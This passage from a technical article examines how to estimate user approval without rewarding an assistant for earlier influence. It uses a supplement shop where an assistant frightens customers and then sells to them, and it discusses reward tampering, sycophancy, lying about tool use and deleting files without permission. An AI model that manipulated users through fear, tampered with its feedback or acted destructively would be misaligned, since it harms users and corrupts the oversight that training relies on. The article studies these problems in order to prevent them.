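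*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem, in which agents can interfere with the feedback they learn from. In its method, decoupled approval, the agent independently draws two actions from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a person to rate the other, which it only proposes. Training then makes the proposed action more or less likely, depending on its rating.

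Suppose the action the agent carries out adds a bonus c to whatever rating the person gives. Write k for the proposal, δ(k) for the person's honest approval of it and π(k) for the probability of drawing it. The training step is proportional to

(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)

where ∇ log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, c has no connection to k. The direction ∇ log π(k) averages to zero over all proposals, so the bonus cancels out on average. Like context-swapping, the method gives the benefit of interference to something other than the action that caused it.

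Uesato and colleagues tested whether training on approval reduces tampering in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples and can move the blocks that record their feedback. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. An agent trained on approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, and one trained with decoupled approval in 6%, the same rate as an agent that learned from feedback it couldn't affect. The approval came from a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can judge actions that nobody has carried out.

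The proof assumes that interference raises the ratings of all proposals equally. In the shop, fear raises approval of the pitch but not of the summary, so a frightened customer would favor the pitch even when it is only a proposal. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails when an action specifically raises its own rating.

Persuasive text is an extreme case of this. An agent can propose moving a block without moving it, but a rater has to read a proposed message to judge it, and by then the message has had its effect. Raters could instead get a neutral description, such as "a warning about rare deficiencies, followed by a recommendation to buy tablets". That would weaken the emotional pull, but the rating would depend on whoever wrote the description, and raters couldn't judge how clear or kind the actual reply was.

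### Customers who have talked with the default assistant

Each comparison so far changes something other than earlier influence.

| Comparison | Knowledge of the context | Person and stakes | Earlier influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who see more or less of a conversation (*Context Does Matter*) | Differs | Same | Differs slightly, since the extra text may sway readers |
| Participants and readers (Svikhnushina and Pu; Cho and colleagues) | Nearly the same | Differs | Differs |
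| Customers and fresh raters in the shop | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Customers of the actual assistant and customers of the default assistant | Nearly the same | Same | Differs |

In the last row, new customers talk with the default assistant and then rate a reply from the actual one, as suggested earlier for a chat company. These customers know about their own diagnosis, and their own money is at stake.

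The shop would randomly assign each customer either the pitch or the summary. It would need about 600 customers per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 58% approval at the usual significance level. Among customers with a diagnosed deficiency, who approve of the pitch 90% of the time and the summary 30%, about a dozen per reply would be enough.

The shop could measure the opening's influence directly by adding a group of customers who talk with the actual assistant, which opens with the alarming message, and then rate the same pitch. They would approve of it 80% of the time, compared with 50% after the plain opening. Because customers get one assistant or the other at random, the 30-point difference is due to the opening, not to differences between the people. Adding this group is easiest to justify if the alarming assistant is already in use.

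Choosing the reply is difficult. A reply copied from one of the actual assistant's own conversations may answer a question that the new customer never asked. If the actual assistant instead writes a fresh reply to the new conversation, the reply fits, but the rating no longer applies to what the assistant wrote in its own conversations. An assistant trained only on such replies would also get no practice at continuing a conversation it had started itself.

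The design doesn't protect against a reply that frightens and sells in the same message, so the shop could also separate the reply's facts from its tone and count only the approval that a plain version gets.

Training a language model takes far more ratings than a shop could collect this way, but designers could use the same method to check the cheaper substitutes. They could have customers of the default assistant rate a few dozen pairs of replies, including some replies meant to frighten. A simulator or a panel of fresh raters shouldn't supply the reward if it picks the reply the customers rated lower in many of those pairs.

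## Replays of logged conversations with turns or labels replaced

Recruiting new customers to talk with the default assistant takes time and money, but a company that has run an assistant for a year already has many logged conversations. Designers want to estimate the counterfactual user's reaction from those logs by changing only what the assistant influenced. This is difficult because customers wrote half of every log, mostly after the assistant had begun to influence them.

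### Three ways to edit a conversation

In one conversation from the supplement shop, a customer asks about magnesium, and the assistant opens with the alarming message. The customer writes, "I'm frightened, what should I buy?" The assistant sends the pitch, and the customer clicks thumbs-up. Designers want to know whether this customer would have approved of the pitch if the assistant had used the plain opening instead.

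Researchers can replace the assistant's turns before the pitch with turns from the default assistant, leaving the customer's turns unchanged. A person or a model then reads the edited transcript and rates the pitch.

They can also regenerate every customer turn after the first. The default assistant answers the customer's first message, a user simulator writes the next customer message, and the two alternate until the conversation reaches the pitch.

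Researchers can also leave the text alone and change a label. They can replace "worried" with "calm", or a thumbs-up with the approval they would expect from a calm customer.

| What designers replace | What they keep from the log | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's earlier turns | Everything the customer wrote, and the reply to be scored | The customer would have written the same messages to the default assistant |
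| The assistant's earlier turns and the customer's later ones | The customer's first message, and the reply to be scored | The simulator responds to the default assistant as this customer would have, and the reply still fits |
| The label of the customer's state or approval | The whole text | Customers who get the new label would react like the logged customers who already had it |

An estimate based on regenerated turns can be no better than the simulator, and simulators often misjudge how people respond to influence.

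### What the assistant's earlier turns do to its later ones

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tests replacing assistant turns in thousands of conversations, though for a different purpose. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V3.2, worked on tasks such as writing code and querying a database. Another model played the user and revealed the requirements one message at a time. All five did worse this way than when they got the whole task at once, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models' own earlier answers were part of the cause.

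Replacing those answers with "Acknowledged" raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average changed little because larger gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions. They fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because a model benefits from seeing its earlier drafts.

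The replacement also shortens the transcript, which might help a model by itself. So in 264 conversations the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original answer. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared only once, so the shorter transcript doesn't explain the gain.

They then replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done clearly worse than when given the whole task. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements are probably luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and a model can answer differently when rerun on identical text. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

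All of these scores measure how well the model did its task, not how a user reacted. The researchers explicitly exclude any effect of the user writing different messages. That is reasonable for their question, since a user working through a list of requirements would write much the same thing whatever the assistant answered. But a path-specific estimate needs the excluded effect, because it depends on how the user would have felt and what they would have written if the assistant had behaved differently.

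Designers can still learn from the experiment that editing earlier turns often changes what the model writes next. If they also let the model rewrite the final reply, they may score a reply that the customer never received.

### A plain opening and a frightened customer

In the shop's edited transcript, "I'm frightened, what should I buy?" now follows a plain message about magnesium, so the customer seems to have arrived frightened.

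Suppose designers edit 1,000 conversations in which the alarming opening led to the pitch. In 800 of them the customer was worried and wrote something like this, so a judge that reads the messages correctly infers worry in those 800. If the judge also knows how each kind of customer reacts, it scores the pitch at 0.9 for the worried customers and 0.4 for the calm ones. The average is 0.80, the same as the ordinary reward. The summary would score 0.52, so training on these scores would still teach the assistant to scare people and then sell to them, even though the designers deleted the alarming opening. A more perceptive judge wouldn't help, because this one already infers correctly which customers were worried and how they would react.

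If designers cut the words about fear and keep the question "What should I buy?", the shortened message still suggests worry, because a calm customer would be more likely to ask whether they need to buy anything. If the judge puts the chance of worry at 0.4, the pitch scores 0.60 and the summary 0.56, so the pitch still wins.

Keeping the customer's messages is safer when a different opening wouldn't have changed them, as when a customer only types an order number. If the shop has ever chosen its openings at random, designers can test this by having a model guess which opening each customer saw from the customer's next message alone. If the model guesses no better than chance, the opening probably had little effect on the messages. It would do much better than chance with messages like the frightened customer's.

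### Labels and the customers who stayed calm

Replacing the label avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the customer from the frightened message. In the earlier calculation, designers relabeled 600 of the 800 worried customers as calm and gave them the 40% approval rate of the 200 who really were calm. This lowered the pitch's score to 0.50.

But those 200 customers had stayed calm through an alarming message, and such people may be hard to impress in general. If the 600 others would have approved of the pitch 60% of the time had nobody alarmed them, they would add 360 approvals to the 80 from the customers who stayed calm and the 180 from the 200 who would have worried anyway. The correct score would then be 0.62, and the relabeled logs would understate it by 12 points.

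Designers could notice this error by checking conversations in which the plain opening led to the pitch. Calm customers in those conversations would include both kinds of people and would approve 55% of the time, compared with 40% for customers who were calm after the alarming opening. But a shop with enough of these conversations has little need to relabel anything, since it can measure approval after the plain opening directly from its logs.

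Labels that a model assigns after reading the finished conversation can also have the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe.

### Counting some conversations more than others

Off-policy evaluation, a standard method in reinforcement learning, leaves the logged text and labels unchanged. It uses one assistant's logs to estimate how a new assistant would perform, giving more weight to conversations that the new assistant would have produced more often than the logged one.

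Write b(a | h) for the probability that the logged assistant gave reply a after history h, and π(a | h) for the new assistant's probability of giving the same reply. A conversation with two assistant turns gets the importance weight

w = [π(a₁ | h₁) ÷ b(a₁ | h₁)] × [π(a₂ | h₂) ÷ b(a₂ | h₂)]

The estimate is the average of w times approval over all logged conversations. The probabilities of the customer's messages cancel out of the weight w because they depend only on the conversation so far, which makes them the same for both assistants. Designers therefore don't need a model of the customer, which is the method's main attraction.

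Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations in which the assistant opened plainly 20% of the time and alarmingly the other 80%, then chose between the pitch and the summary with equal probability. To evaluate an assistant that always opens plainly and then pitches, designers give each conversation that follows this pattern a weight of (1 ÷ 0.2) × (1 ÷ 0.5) = 10, and all others a weight of zero. If 100 conversations follow the pattern and 50 of them end in approval, the estimated approval rate is 10 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50.

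| Assistant to evaluate | Matching conversations | Approvals | Weight | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain, then summary | 100 | 58 | 10 | 0.58 |
| Always plain, then pitch | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Always alarming, then summary | 400 | 208 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| Always alarming, then pitch | 400 | 320 | 2.5 | 0.80 |

These estimates are correct and match the ordinary rewards from the original example. Alarm followed by the pitch scores highest because the method evaluates an assistant's whole policy, including any approval it gets through fear. Reweighting can't remove that approval, since every logged customer who read the alarming opening experienced all of its effects together.

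Designers can get the pitch's path-specific score of 0.50 from the second row, where the pitch follows the default assistant's opening. This method works for the final reply but not for the opening that asks about symptoms, because no assistant's logs can show how the same customer would reply to two different openings.

The logs must also contain enough behavior like the default assistant's. If the shop's assistant had opened plainly only 1% of the time, about five of the 1,000 conversations would have both the plain opening and the pitch. Each would have a weight of 200, so one more approval would raise the estimate by 0.2. If the assistant had never opened plainly, the logs would contain no conversations to reweight.

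This problem gets much worse in longer conversations. If an assistant has an independent 50% chance of behaving like the default on each turn, it will do so for 20 turns in a row in about one conversation in a million. Two assistants also rarely write the same message word for word, so designers would have to sort messages into kinds, such as plain and alarming, and assume that all messages of one kind affect customers equally.

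The weights are also wrong if the assistant chose its replies using information missing from the log. Suppose it remembered from last month that a customer was anxious and picked the alarming opening for that reason. Customers who got the plain opening would then be calmer to begin with.

A company can prevent several of these problems by having its assistant follow the default in a small, randomly chosen share of conversations and recording the selection probability. This takes little effort, much less than reconstructing the missing behavior later.

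### Running a model again

Researchers can routinely restart a conversation with a language model that has no memory of the first run, which they can't do with a customer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, study unexpected model behavior by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses to each version. In one case, a model had made a coding error, apparently because two parameters had misleading names. They could test this by renaming the parameters and counting how often the error recurred.

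A second model wrote an explanation of each behavior after running 5 to 15 such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results but don't treat the explanations as ground truth, because many probably leave out important details or are partly wrong. A judge who reads the shop's transcript and concludes that the customer approved out of fear gives the same sort of explanation without running any experiments.

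The remedy in *Resist and Update* for caving in to pressure also depends on running the same model a second time with the pressure removed. Yang and Yeung tested the remedy on prompts that state how reliable each signal is, so they could calculate what the model should believe.

The remedy also requires a place to insert the unpressured answer. In a 28-layer network, the researchers found that the answer settles at about layer 24. When they copied the activity there from a run with the opposite answer, the model switched its answer 95% of the time, compared with 3% when they copied it from a run with the same answer. Designers can't do this with a customer, because they have no second run and no way to copy a calmer state into the first.

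The technique might work on a simulated customer, however, because the simulator is a model. Designers could run the simulator on a conversation with the default assistant, then copy the internal activity that represents worry into a run where the simulator reads the pitch. This could stop the simulator from inferring worry from the pitch. Designers would first have to find that activity, though, and worry may be harder to isolate than the answer to a two-option question.

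### How Anthropic and OpenAI replay conversations

AI companies use replays to test new models before release. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes tests that start with conversations in which an older Claude model had been sycophantic and which users had shared through the company's feedback button. Anthropic gives part of each conversation to a new model, which reads the older model's replies as its own, and grades what the new model writes next. The test is deliberately hard, because a model tends to stay consistent with its apparent earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were less sycophantic than earlier models.

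Anthropic had earlier used the same method on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic notes that this test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's replies, not how well it would do from the beginning. In a separate replay test for sycophancy, which used a broad set of older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time.

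In the shop, this kind of replay would keep the alarming opening and the frightened customer and change only the assistant's reply. It could show whether a new assistant calms the customer or sells them tablets, but not how the customer would have felt without the alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI uses replays to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations with the previous model at a randomly chosen user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted problems such as lying about using a tool. After release, they counted the same problems in real use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating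 deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so it mattered less which model had written the earlier turns.

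Which model produced the logged sessions mattered more in a test from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic took coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them just before that point, and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each take the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 whichever model's sessions they used, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model the sessions came from. The results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI sampled ordinary conversations, while Anthropic chose the moments before a destructive act.

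None of these tests estimates how users would react. OpenAI's replays cover a single reply and leave out how users adapt to a new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't clearly improve the forecasts. But they were forecasting the model's misbehavior, which could stay about the same even if users' trust or mood changed a lot.

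Still, OpenAI's procedure could supply most of what a path-specific reward needs if the logs came from the default assistant. Designers would take real conversations between customers and the default assistant, cut them before a reply, and have the actual assistant write that reply. They wouldn't have to edit the customers' messages, because the customers were already responding to the default assistant.

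In 1,000 such conversations from the shop, 200 customers would be worried and 800 calm. The judge that gave the pitch 0.80 in the edited transcripts would give it 0.50 here, and the summary 0.58. The actual assistant couldn't raise these scores by frightening customers earlier, because it wasn't part of the earlier conversation. But it could still frighten them in the reply itself, and a judge would still be estimating how customers would have reacted to a message they never saw.

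The default assistant must also have served real customers. In most companies' logs, the nearest equivalent is the previous model, and the company may have trained it on users' approval too.
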